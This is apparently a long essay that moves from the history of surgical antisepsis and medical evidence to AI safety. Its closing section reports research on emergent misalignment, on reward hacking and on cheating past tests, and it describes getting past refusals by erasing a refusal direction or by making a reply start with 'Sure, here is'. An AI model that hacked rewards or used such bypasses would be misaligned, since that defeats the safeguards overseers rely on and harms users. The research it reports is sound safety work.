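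Steam spread slowly because it made dressings wet. Boiling rusted instruments and blunted their blades. Ernst von Bergmann's clinic in Berlin solved these problems one by one. His assistant Curt Schimmelbusch boiled instruments for five minutes in water with a little washing soda, which prevented rust, and laid them on a wire rack to keep them from knocking together. When an international congress came to Berlin in 1890, the clinic demonstrated its methods on a bacterium that turns blue as it grows, so visitors could see without a microscope whether the germs were dead.

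Lister sensibly objected to relying on sterile dressings alone. If discharge soaked through one, germs could grow back along it to the wound, so he wanted the dressing to contain an antiseptic as well. Symonds added that nobody can boil a surgeon's hands or a patient's skin. In practice, hospitals used both antiseptics and heat sterilisation. Ogston had used Lister's antiseptic spray so keenly that his students wrote a comic song about it. His infirmary bought a steriliser for instruments in 1892, and by about 1896 his list of operating equipment no longer included the spray.

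### Lawson Tait

Lawson Tait (1845–1899), an abdominal surgeon in Birmingham, was the most successful of Lister's opponents. As a student in Edinburgh in the 1860s, he had watched surgeons remove about thirty ovarian and other abdominal tumours, and every patient had died. In 1882 he reported a hundred ovariotomies (operations to remove a diseased ovary) "without any of the Listerian details", with three deaths. In 1884 and 1885 he performed 139 in a row without losing a patient.

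Symonds reports that 187 of 399 ovariotomy patients (47 per cent) died in a series published in 1871, and that by 1890 Knowsley Thornton, who used antiseptics, had reduced mortality among his own patients to 2 per cent. Tait disagreed completely with Thornton about antiseptics but had nearly the same results.

Tait, in *A Criticism of the "Germ Theory of Disease"* (1894), credited his success to "absolute cleanliness", fresh air and keeping patients apart. He had repaired torn tissue after childbirth in well over a thousand women, and two of them died. He gave the death rate as ".02 per cent", but two in a thousand is 0.2 per cent. He said he had never seen erysipelas in his own practice.

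Tait thought these results refuted germ theory. If a single germ in a wound could kill, he argued, men would die from cutting themselves shaving. This was a good argument against the early Listerians, who had treated every germ as dangerous, but germ theory does not imply that. Whether a wound becomes infected depends on which bacteria enter it, how many there are, and how well the tissue resists them.

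On this account, Tait's methods should have worked. Washing removes many bacteria from hands and instruments even without killing them, and Koch had conceded that washing in carbolic acid did at least that. Separating patients kept bacteria in one woman's wound from reaching another's. By keeping carbolic acid out of the abdomen, Tait also avoided damaging the tissue that had to fight off any remaining germs. And he usually cut through unbroken skin in planned operations, whereas Lister had begun with dirt-filled limbs crushed by cartwheels and machines, so cleanliness might well have been enough for Tait's patients but not for Lister's.

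Tait made the same mistake about typhus. He pointed out that the disease had always appeared in Edinburgh where more than 200 people lived on an acre, and hardly ever where there were fewer than 150. The city knocked down its worst tenements, and typhus fell from more than 6,000 infirmary cases in the epidemic of 1847–48 to six in the whole city in 1893. Tait concluded that crowding was the cause and the germ a "mere agent". He was right that the germ alone did not produce an epidemic, but he wrongly inferred that it was unimportant. Bacteriologists later found that body lice carry the germ from person to person, which is why crowding matters so much.

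When surgeons turned to asepsis, Tait said they had finally adopted what he had preached for years. He was partly right, and Tröhler traces asepsis back to the "cleanliness school" that Tait belonged to. Symonds replied that "clean" now meant "free from germs", which is not the same as looking clean. The London surgeon Robert Liston used clean lint in 1842 and avoided one kind of plaster because it was dirty, but he still expected his amputation wounds to fill with pus.

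### The ward that nobody set aside

*The Lancet* repeatedly suggested that a teaching hospital could settle the dispute by using only antisepsis in one ward and comparing the results with those of its other wards. The French surgeon Anthelme Richerand had proposed something similar in 1825. Tröhler knows of nobody who carried out the comparison in the form *The Lancet* suggested.

Comparing two wards in the same building in the same year would have removed the main weakness of everyone's figures. Between the 1860s and the 1880s, hospitals were rebuilt or cleaned up and surgeons changed how they operated, so a fall in deaths might have had several causes. The two wards would have shared most of these changes. One might still have had an outbreak or a better surgeon, but the hospital could have swapped the wards' methods halfway through or sent patients to them alternately, as the hospital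 in Vienna had done by timetable.

If antisepsis reduced deaths after amputation from 40 to 15 per cent, a hospital would have needed about fifty patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual modern standard. Lister's Glasgow wards had about fifteen amputations a year, so one ward would have needed more than three years, but a few hospitals together could have finished in a year.

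By the 1880s, however, surgeons were debating whether antisepsis was better than careful cleanliness. If it reduced deaths only from 5 to 3 per cent, a comparison would need about 1,500 patients in each group to detect the difference. In 1894 Tait asked for two lists of 500 amputations below the knee, one with Lister's methods and one without. Those lists would probably have been long enough to show a benefit only if antisepsis reduced deaths from 5 per cent to below 2. Tait accepted that his ovariotomies could not settle the matter, because their results depended too much on the surgeon's skill.

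Tait had come closest to running a proper trial himself. For more than two years he compared groups of patients while using weaker and weaker carbolic acid, ending with plain water. He found that patients recovered more easily as the acid got weaker, and he stopped using it. He showed his charts to the Surgical Society of Ireland in 1882, but the printed report contains no numbers, so nobody can check the result. In 1890 he called the research of his day "utterly futile" because everybody was "treating everything in every kind of way". When some surgeons objected that planned experiments would limit their freedom, Tait replied that what they had was "not liberty at all, but licence".

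Without a trial, surgeons on both sides kept comparing their results with the past, and each found figures that supported his view. They also had little evidence about which parts of Lister's system mattered. Experiments by Johann Mikulicz in 1880 and John Duncan in 1883 found that the spray gave little or no protection against germs in the air. In 1883 Lister himself called the spray the least important part of his system, but he kept using it until 1887. A hospital could have used the spray on half its patients and found out much sooner whether it helped.

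Surgeons in neighbouring wards were already operating without antisepsis, so a trial could have compared their patients with Lister's. Lister might have thought it wrong to withhold antisepsis for the sake of a comparison, but this trial need not have deprived anyone of it. The hospital would have had to record who was treated where and agree beforehand on what to count.

### Ether and the surgeon's hands

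Anaesthesia spread much faster than antisepsis. On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a tumour from the patient's neck. Robert Liston amputated a leg under ether in London that December, and within months surgeons across Europe were using it, although nobody knew how it worked.

In his 2013 *New Yorker* essay "Slow Ideas", the American surgeon Atul Gawande compares ether with antisepsis. He argues that ether relieved pain that everyone in the room could see and hear, whereas antisepsis fought invisible germs whose effects appeared days later. Both helped patients, he adds, but only ether made the surgeon's work easier. Patients under ether didn't scream, while the carbolic acid used for antisepsis burned the surgeon's hands.

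The historical evidence supports him on the burdens of the method. Schimmelbusch complained that the acid softened and damaged the skin of surgeons' hands and passed into their urine. Ogston's notes from 1883 call for five assistants at an operation, one of them just to work the spray. But German surgeons put up with the same acid and adopted the method sooner, so its unpleasantness cannot fully explain the delay in Britain. The benefit was also not always hard to see, as Ogston found when he looked at the knee.

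I would add a difference in the evidence that each innovation needed.

The first patient who slept through an amputation was enough to convince surgeons that ether worked, because they all knew what the operation was like without it. To see the benefit of carbolic acid, a surgeon usually had to compare death rates, because some patients with wounds recovered without it and others died despite it.

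Ether's success also looks smoother in hindsight than it did at the time. Brown describes the Aberdeen surgeon William Keith, who refused to use chloroform, a later anaesthetic, and told patients to trust for a minute in "Dr Keith and God". In 1870 *The Lancet* published concerns that newspaper reports of deaths under chloroform were frightening patients. Anaesthesia had made longer and deeper operations possible, and by the 1860s surgeons were increasingly alarmed by how many patients died of infection afterwards.

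### Clean hands in modern hospitals

Hospital staff today know that their hands carry bacteria but still often fail to clean them. According to the World Health Organization's web page *Hand hygiene*, intensive care staff cleaned their hands on an average of 59.6 per cent of the occasions when they should have, in data up to 2018. The figure was 64.5 per cent in high-income countries and 9.1 per cent in low-income ones.

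Part of the problem is a lack of equipment. WHO's *Key facts and figures* estimates that half of the world's health facilities lack basic means of cleaning hands where staff treat patients. But a lack of equipment does not explain why staff in rich hospitals miss a third of their opportunities to clean their hands. They may not realise it. In *Compliance and Performance of Hand Hygiene in Dutch General Practice Offices*, family doctors reported cleaning their hands 80 per cent of the time, while electronic dispensers recorded 38 per cent.

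The best-known attempt to improve hand hygiene took place at the university hospital in Geneva, and *Antibiotic stewardship and horizontal infection control are more effective than screening* gives the main results. Observers watched more than 20,000 opportunities for hand hygiene between 1994 and 1997, and compliance rose from 48 to 66 per cent. The share of patients with an infection caught in hospital fell from 16.9 to 9.9 per cent. Transmission of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, fell from 2.16 to 0.93 cases per 10,000 patient-days.

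Pittet (2000), in *Effectiveness of a hospital-wide programme to improve compliance with hand hygiene*, attributed much of the gain in compliance to bottles of alcohol handrub at the bedside, which meant staff no longer had to walk to a sink. This fits Gawande's argument, since the programme made it easier for staff to keep their hands clean. However, Walling notes in a summary for family doctors that the improvement was largely limited to nurses.

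The evidence that cleaner hands caused the fall in infections is weaker. The Geneva study had no comparison hospital, so it compared results with earlier ones from the same hospital, as Lister had. Pittet reported only that the improvement coincided with fewer infections. Pittet and Allegranzi (2018) later cited the study in *Preventing sepsis in healthcare* to support the claim that hand hygiene alone can halve hospital infections. Recorded infections fell by 41 per cent, and the study could not show that hand hygiene alone caused this.

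Fear also makes staff clean their hands, but the effect wears off. Ling and How (2012), in *Impact of a hospital-wide hand hygiene promotion strategy on healthcare-associated infections*, report that hand hygiene compliance at Singapore General Hospital was high during the SARS outbreak but had fallen to 20 per cent by January 2007. A programme of training, reminders, feedback and changes to the wards raised it to 61 per cent by 2010.

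Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a smaller decline in compliance at a hospital in Wuhan, from 90 to 83 per cent, after China relaxed its COVID-19 controls. Compliance was lowest after contact with body fluids, when staff often wore gloves and seem to have thought these were enough. Infections rose over the same period, but mainly in the airways, and the months with the worst hand hygiene did not reliably have the most infections. The relaxed controls may explain the rise better than the decline in hand hygiene does.

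Knowing why a practice works is neither sufficient nor necessary for its adoption. The staff in Geneva could draw on more than a century of bacteriology, yet before the programme they cleaned their hands less than half the time, while ether was adopted without a known mechanism. Antisepsis is a less clear example, because Lister always had a theory and needed parts of it to design his dressings. But surgeons could adopt his method before they agreed on the theory. In the early 1880s, when the method was already routine in many British hospitals, Ogston argued that the bacteria he named *Staphylococcus* caused abscesses, and Lister and Cheyne at first disputed this.

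## When are good results enough to act on without a mechanism?

Surgeons began using ether within months of seeing it work, and few people now think they should have waited for an explanation. But physicians bled patients for centuries because bleeding seemed to help. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether outcome evidence can ever justify a treatment without a known mechanism.

### What it takes to establish a cause

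In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that, to establish a cause, medical researchers normally need evidence that the outcome differs with and without the supposed cause, and evidence that some mechanism could explain the difference. Philosophers call this the Russo–Williamson thesis.

The second requirement guards against coincidence. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain mentions that Maine's divorce rate once correlated almost perfectly with margarine consumption. Nobody concludes that margarine causes divorce, because nobody can think of a way it could.

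The answer depends largely on whether researchers must know what the mechanism is or only have good reason to think there is one. Semmelweis met the weaker standard fairly well, because Kolletschka's death and the drop in mortality while the staff avoided the morgue both pointed to the doctors' hands. Nobody met the stronger standard until bacteriologists found the streptococcus. The rabbit experiments were too crude to add much, though Scholl would count them as an essential part of the argument.

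The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), gave nine considerations for deciding whether an association is causal. One was biological plausibility, but he wrote, "this is a feature I am convinced we cannot demand." What seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. Hill quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous for a passenger who caught typhus on an emigrant ship to blame other people's vermin, although lice do carry the disease.

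Hill's best example came from a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer, when about one death was expected from national rates. Another eleven died of nasal sinus cancer, when the expected number was less than one. Deaths from most other causes were close to normal. The refinery had changed some of its processes in 1923, before anyone recognised the hazard, and no man who started work after that year had developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted anyone would hesitate to call this proof of a grave industrial danger.

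He did ask that a causal explanation not seriously conflict with known facts about the disease, a requirement he called coherence. This requirement can also mislead, as it misled Dubois in Paris about healthy carriers of childbed fever.

Supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s, usually rank randomised trials well above reasoning about mechanisms. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups should otherwise differ only by luck. This guards against many of the false explanations that a mechanism would help to exclude, so researchers can interpret the result without knowing how the treatment works.

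In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), the philosopher Alex Broadbent describes two attitudes among epidemiologists. Those who take the "mechanistic stance" infer a cause only when they have identified the mechanism, while those who take the "black box stance" think they can and should infer causes without one. A published mechanism may add little support to a result, since a clever author can invent one for almost any result. In *Turtles all the way down* (2021), Buis and van Roosmalen observe that many researchers describe a possible mechanism at length because they assume it reflects well on their work.

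The weaker version of the Russo–Williamson thesis seems about right when the outcome evidence is poor. As that evidence improves, researchers need a mechanism less. Hill's refinery example shows that they can sometimes act without one, even without a trial.

### A rule for acting

Doctors often have to act before they have established a cause. Hill argued that how much evidence they need should depend on what happens if they are wrong. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, because patients could manage without it. He would have wanted very strong evidence before making people stop smoking or burn a fuel they disliked.

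We can write this idea as a rule. Adopt a measure now if

p × B > C + S + F

Here is what each term means, with handwashing in Vienna as the example.

| Term | Meaning | Handwashing in the first clinic, per year |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the measure works | 5%, for a firm sceptic |
| B | Harm averted if it works | About 300 deaths |
| C | Cost of carrying it out | Chlorinated lime and staff time |
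| S | Expected harm from side effects | Sore hands |
| F | Expected harm from false reassurance | Deaths caused by staff taking less care because they trust the wash |

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Both sides of the rule must be in the same unit, such as lives or money.

The first clinic had 3,556 births in 1848, and its mortality had fallen from 9.92 per cent in 1841–46 to 1.27 per cent. B is therefore about 308 deaths averted that year (3,556 × 0.0865). A sceptic who gave the washing only a 5 per cent chance of working should still have expected it to save about fifteen lives a year. Using the second clinic as a comparison lowers B to 217 deaths and the expected saving to about eleven lives.

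The drawbacks were small by comparison. If each woman had ten examinations and the examiner washed for five minutes before every one, washing would have taken nearly 3,000 hours a year, spread among all the doctors and students. False reassurance would have cancelled the benefit only if it made the staff careless enough to cause another fifteen deaths a year. They had been going straight from corpses to patients, so they had little room to become more careless.

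The 5 per cent is made up, but the argument doesn't depend on its exact value. If the drawbacks of washing were together as bad as one death a year, washing would be worthwhile with any chance of working above about 0.3 per cent. To justify rejecting it, Klein would have needed to be more than 99 per cent sure that it was useless, and natural variation was not nearly a good enough argument for that.

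However, almost any easy ritual can satisfy this rule. Silencing the priest's bell was easy and might have helped. A hospital that adopted every such idea at once would exhaust its staff's patience and would not know which measure had worked. Hospitals also need to compare a measure with a sensible alternative. Mortality had also been low while the staff avoided corpses, so a ban on dissection might have saved many of the same women. One advantage of washing was that it let students continue doing autopsies.

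### When waiting is better

A measure can pass this test and still be worth delaying if a short trial would show whether it works. Suppose a new treatment is equally likely to save a net 100 lives a year or to cause a net 80 deaths a year. Its expected benefit is 50 lives a year and its expected harm is 40, so it passes the test. Now suppose a one-year trial would settle which outcome is the real one. Three policies can then be compared over ten years.

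| Policy | Expected lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now and never check | 100 |
| Wait for the trial, then adopt only if it works | 450 |
| Adopt now, learn the answer within a year, and stop if it fails | 460 |

Waiting is far better than adopting the treatment and never checking. But it is slightly worse than adopting the treatment while checking, because the hospital gives up a year of expected benefit. Waiting therefore makes most sense when adoption would prevent checking or be hard to reverse.

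The last policy is often unavailable in medicine, because once every patient receives a treatment, there are no untreated patients left for comparison. Lister used his carbolic spray for sixteen years, and treating more patients with it did little to show whether it was necessary. A hospital can avoid this problem by giving a new treatment to half its patients at first, which also limits the damage if the treatment is harmful.

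The hospital in Vienna had little reason to wait. Delaying handwashing by a year would have saved some chlorinated lime and washing time, but even by the sceptic's estimate it would have led to an expected fifteen more deaths. The hospital could also compare the first clinic's results with the second clinic's while the first clinic washed.

### Limes, sleeping babies and heart drugs

Semmelweis and Lister are famous because later doctors decided they were largely right. Most physicians who had good results with a useless remedy have been forgotten, so a rule for acting on good results without a mechanism may work less well in other cases than in Semmelweis's.

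Pierre Louis, a physician in Paris, compared 77 pneumonia patients whose doctors had bled them at different times, in a study that Lynøe and colleagues list beside those of Semmelweis and Lister. Patients bled later did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and some of them may already have been recovering when they were bled. A doctor who bled such patients would have seen many of them get well, whether or not the bleeding helped.

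#### Scurvy

Scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, used to kill many sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind split twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. If exactly two of the twelve were going to recover whatever they were given, the chance that both would be in the citrus pair was 1 in 66, which matches the p-value of 0.015 that Lynøe and colleagues calculated. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice generally in 1795, and scurvy became rare on its ships.

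In the 1860s the Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies. Limes were just as sour, and many people thought the acid prevented scurvy. But fresh lime juice contained only about a quarter as much vitamin C as lemon juice, and the Navy's processing and storage destroyed much of that. The problem went unnoticed because steamships were faster, so crews seldom went without fresh food long enough to develop scurvy.

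Scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76. The official inquiry blamed the expedition's leader for sending sledge parties out without lime juice, although the men had been drinking it on the ships all winter. Scientists did not isolate vitamin C until around 1930.

Lind's evidence justified giving sailors lemons, but the Navy later wrongly assumed that it also applied to limes. A mistaken theory of why lemons worked made the substitution look safe. Another trial like Lind's could have exposed the error without anyone knowing about vitamins.

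#### Infant sleeping position

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the death of a baby under one year old that remains unexplained after a full investigation. For decades, many experts told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly because they feared that a baby lying on its back would choke on vomit. Doctors had also seen premature babies with lung trouble breathe better on their fronts, and some applied this observation to healthy babies at home.

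The first evidence that sleeping on the front was dangerous for babies was weak. The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) describes a 1944 study in which 68 per cent of the babies who had died were lying on their fronts, but that means little without knowing how healthy babies slept. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) combined later studies that made better comparisons. In the evidence available by 1970, the odds of SIDS were about 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was only 1.15, so this evidence was far from conclusive. Official advice still took another twenty years to change.

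The decision rule would have favoured changing babies' sleeping position much earlier. In the United States, SIDS killed 1.3 babies per 1,000 births in 1990 and 0.6 in 2002, after campaigns to put babies on their backs. With about four million births a year, that is around 2,800 fewer deaths annually. Even a 5 per cent chance of preventing that many deaths would have meant an expected 140 lives saved a year, and turning a baby over is free. The main risk to check was that more babies would choke.

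The campaigns probably did not cause the whole decline. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Clinical Evidence Handbook* notes that deaths had begun to fall in some countries before the national campaigns, and that a randomised trial is unlikely. It also notes that the cause of SIDS is unknown by definition. Researchers suspect that babies sleeping on their fronts wake less easily or breathe in their own exhaled air, but parents could put babies to sleep on their backs without knowing which explanation was right.

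#### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppressed those beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes how the trial of that name (CAST) tested this idea. CAST admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

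The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The drugs did suppress the extra beats, so the first half of the mechanism was correct. But the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing them did not improve survival and could increase mortality. The extra beats were a surrogate outcome, something easy to measure that researchers hope will stand in for what patients care about.

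A doctor who applied the decision rule before CAST could easily have made the wrong choice by assuming that the side effects were close to zero. Suppose she was 70 per cent sure that the drugs would halve the death rate and thought there was a 30 per cent chance of the harm that CAST later found. Per thousand patients, she should have expected to save about 12 lives and lose about 15. Confidence in a drug's mechanism does not make the drug safe, because it may have other effects. Chlorinated lime on a doctor's hands was far less likely to harm a patient than a drug that changes how the heart conducts electricity.

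### What a mechanism adds

Knowing the correct mechanism makes it easier to choose a substitute. If the Navy's suppliers had known that vitamin C cured scurvy, they could have measured it in limes before buying them. Without that knowledge, the safe course is to test every substitute by its results, which is slower and may require people to fall ill. Semmelweis was luckier than the Navy. He relied on a partly wrong theory when he replaced one chlorine solution with a cheaper one, but the replacement worked.

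Knowing the mechanism also helps people decide whether a result will apply under new conditions. If sleeping on the front helps premature babies because their lungs are weak, doctors have no reason to expect the same benefit in healthy babies. Hospital staff also watch premature babies closely, while parents at home are usually asleep. Doctors who knew only that front sleeping had helped one group could not reliably predict its effect on another.

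Knowing the mechanism can also help people foresee failure. Hill helped design the first large randomised trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic, against tuberculosis. After six months, 4 of 55 treated patients had died, compared with 14 of 52 who had only bed rest. Yet according to *Protocol*, a 2025 plan for a review of research on face masks, Hill did not think this result established that the drug worked, because bacteria could become resistant to it. After five years, 32 of the treated patients and 35 of the others had died, so most of the benefit had disappeared. Doctors learned to give a second drug alongside streptomycin to keep resistant bacteria from taking over.

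These advantages depend on the mechanism being right. People wrongly trusted limes because of the acid theory of scurvy, and two deadly drugs because of the theory of extra heartbeats. An untested mechanism can help people decide what to try or watch for, but it can be worse than none if they use it as a reason to stop measuring outcomes.

### Medicine as a model for machine learning

The philosopher Alex John London applied this history to artificial intelligence in 2019. Critics had argued that doctors should not trust a machine-learning program, which finds its own patterns in data, if nobody could explain its conclusions. London replied that doctors already rely on many treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies moods.

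London also argued that medical theories have often been less reliable than tests. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed this would stop the disease from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked just as well. He concluded that hospitals should judge a machine-learning system by careful tests of its accuracy and use it only for tasks on which it has passed. Hospitals would harm patients by insisting on a less accurate system because people can explain it.

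A drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the drug, but a test of a diagnostic program may show only that it gives the right answers on stored records. That is closer to showing that a drug suppresses extra heartbeats than to showing that it helps patients. London recognised this and wanted trials that measured the effect on patients.

*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops his argument. Ratti and Zuchowski call the comparison a "generative analogy", meaning that it suggests a way to investigate machine learning but does not predict that the systems will be reliable. They start from the point that a drug becomes a treatment only when researchers have also found the right dose, the right patients and the outcome it improves, a package known as an "intervention ensemble". Outside those limits, the same drug may be useless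 or dangerous.

They propose a similar package for machine learning, called a "learning ensemble", which records the data and conditions under which developers built the system, how well it performed, and what job it is supposed to do. They say a system has ensemble-reliability if it works consistently in its original setting, and use-reliability if it also works in a new one. Semmelweis's first washing rule had ensemble-reliability, because it worked while corpses were the main danger, but it lacked use-reliability, because it failed when the doctors examined a woman with a discharging cancer.

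A program for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows why it matters what the predictions are used for. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The rating was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. But a hospital that used the program to decide who needed intensive care might have sent them home. Ratti and Zuchowski blame the mismatch between the data and the intended use, and say that documenting both could have revealed it.

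Ratti and Zuchowski go too far, though, when they call transparency "redundant". Researchers noticed the asthma problem because a simpler model, trained on the same data, had learned a rule they could read. Documentation helps only if somebody thinks to ask the right question, but a readable model can expose a problem nobody suspected. Ratti and Zuchowski themselves recommend tools that show which parts of an image a program uses, since these can reveal that it relies on something irrelevant to the disease.

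Their example from cancer research also shows the value of background knowledge. In 2020 a team reported that a program could identify cancers from traces of microbes in tumours, with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy. Biologists had reason to distrust these figures because some of the microbes were species that nobody had ever found in humans, including some from extreme environments. In 2023 a second team showed that much of the supposed microbial DNA was probably mislabelled human DNA.

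### Intellectual debt

Zittrain gives the strongest reason to worry about treating unexplained results as normal. He compares using an answer before understanding it to borrowing money. People get the benefit immediately and take on an "intellectual debt", which they can repay later by working out the explanation. He accepts some of this debt, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, but he worries about what happens when the debts accumulate.

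An unexplained system may fail in ways its users cannot foresee. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, yet Google's image-recognition program classified it as guacamole. They also painted a model turtle so that the program classified it as a rifle. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed either weakness, because such images would not turn up by chance.

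Unexplained measures may also interfere with one another. Ten drugs can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. Researchers who understand how each drug works can concentrate on the dangerous combinations, while those who don't must test far more of them or wait for patients to fall ill. People overlook this problem when they apply the decision rule to one measure at a time, because each measure may pass by itself even though the whole collection is unsafe.

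Zittrain's third worry is that nobody will go back and find out why a system works. Once it works, there is less incentive to explain it. Companies may be satisfied with it as it is, and they often keep private the data that academics would need to study it. London's argument does not remove this problem, because a test can show that a system works today without giving anyone a reason to find out why.

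Zittrain therefore proposes a "balance sheet" of intellectual debt, a public record of where society relies on answers it cannot explain. Companies would deposit copies of important data and algorithms with an independent body, so that researchers could study the riskiest cases first. An unexplained medical prediction, for example, should be studied before an unexplained pizza recipe. If the Navy had kept such a record, it would have listed lemon juice as a remedy that worked for unknown reasons, and its buyers would have had reason to test limes before changing suppliers.

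## Which AI safety measures work for reasons not yet understood?

London and Zittrain both compared AI systems with drugs that work for unknown reasons. Scherer (2017) made the same comparison earlier in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. His main example was Edward Jenner, who vaccinated people against smallpox in the 1790s, long before anyone discovered viruses. Like London, he concluded that AI systems nobody can explain should pass rigorous tests before people use them.

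All three writers asked whether people should use an AI system they don't understand. The comparison with Semmelweis concerns something narrower, a protective measure that developers apply to such a system. No substantial published work seems to compare handwashing in Vienna with an AI safety measure, so the comparison has to start from the measures.

### Training on preferences and principles

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant largely by training it on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. The developers use these rankings to train a second model to predict how much people will like an answer.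 Finally, they train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model also judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgements replace human rankings of how harmful the answers are.

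Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a large effect on a language model's ordinary behaviour. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The effect on harmful output was smaller. The RLHF models produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, and no less when it didn't.

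Researchers know less about what changes inside the model. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) calls the reduction in toxic output superficial at best, because hostile users can still find prompts that produce such output. The paper cites research showing that safety training mainly alters the first few words of a reply. A model that starts with an apology will usually go on to refuse, but an attacker who can make it start with "Sure, here is" may get the rest of the answer.

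In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open chat models and found that refusal depended on a single direction in each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. When they erased this direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. In the same year Andrew Lee and colleagues examined a small model, GPT-2 medium, before and after preference training. The components that promoted toxic words were almost unchanged, but the model had learned to avoid activating them.

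These experiments explain part of the mechanism, but only for refusals and toxic language. Arditi's is strong evidence because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the behaviour change. Developers also want the training to make a model honest in situations that none of the ranked examples covered, and nobody has yet explained as clearly how it does that.

### Emergent misalignment

Inoculation prompting is a remedy for a surprising side effect of training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. The examples showed an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model learned to write insecure code, and it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this spread from a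 narrow fault to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reported bad answers 20 per cent of the time on ordinary questions and 65 per cent of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment even with harmless training data, by teaching a model to express unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

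One of Betley's control experiments suggested a remedy. The researchers kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The model did not show broad misalignment on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues proposed that the request gave the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code, so the examples no longer implied that the assistant was malicious.

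### Asking for the fault during training

To use inoculation prompting, developers identify the fault they expect the training examples to teach. They write a short instruction asking for that fault and put it in front of each example, leaving the answers unchanged. Then they train the model as usual and remove the instruction before anyone uses the model.

Tan and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they began every example with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment, which greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow fault in their training examples, so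 those trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four other faults, including abusive replies and agreement with users' wrong answers. In one test they trained a model only on programs that cheated by passing the test shown in the question while failing on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after the training than before. It had apparently learned about programming from the examples without learning to cheat.

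Anthropic then tested the method in the kind of training it uses for its commercial models. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Models that learned to hack Anthropic's training tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and that Anthropic began using it to train its Claude models. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), the company has since used it in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

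Preference training was less reliable on the same problem. When MacDiarmid and colleagues applied RLHF to the models that had learned to hack, the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

### Why might it work?

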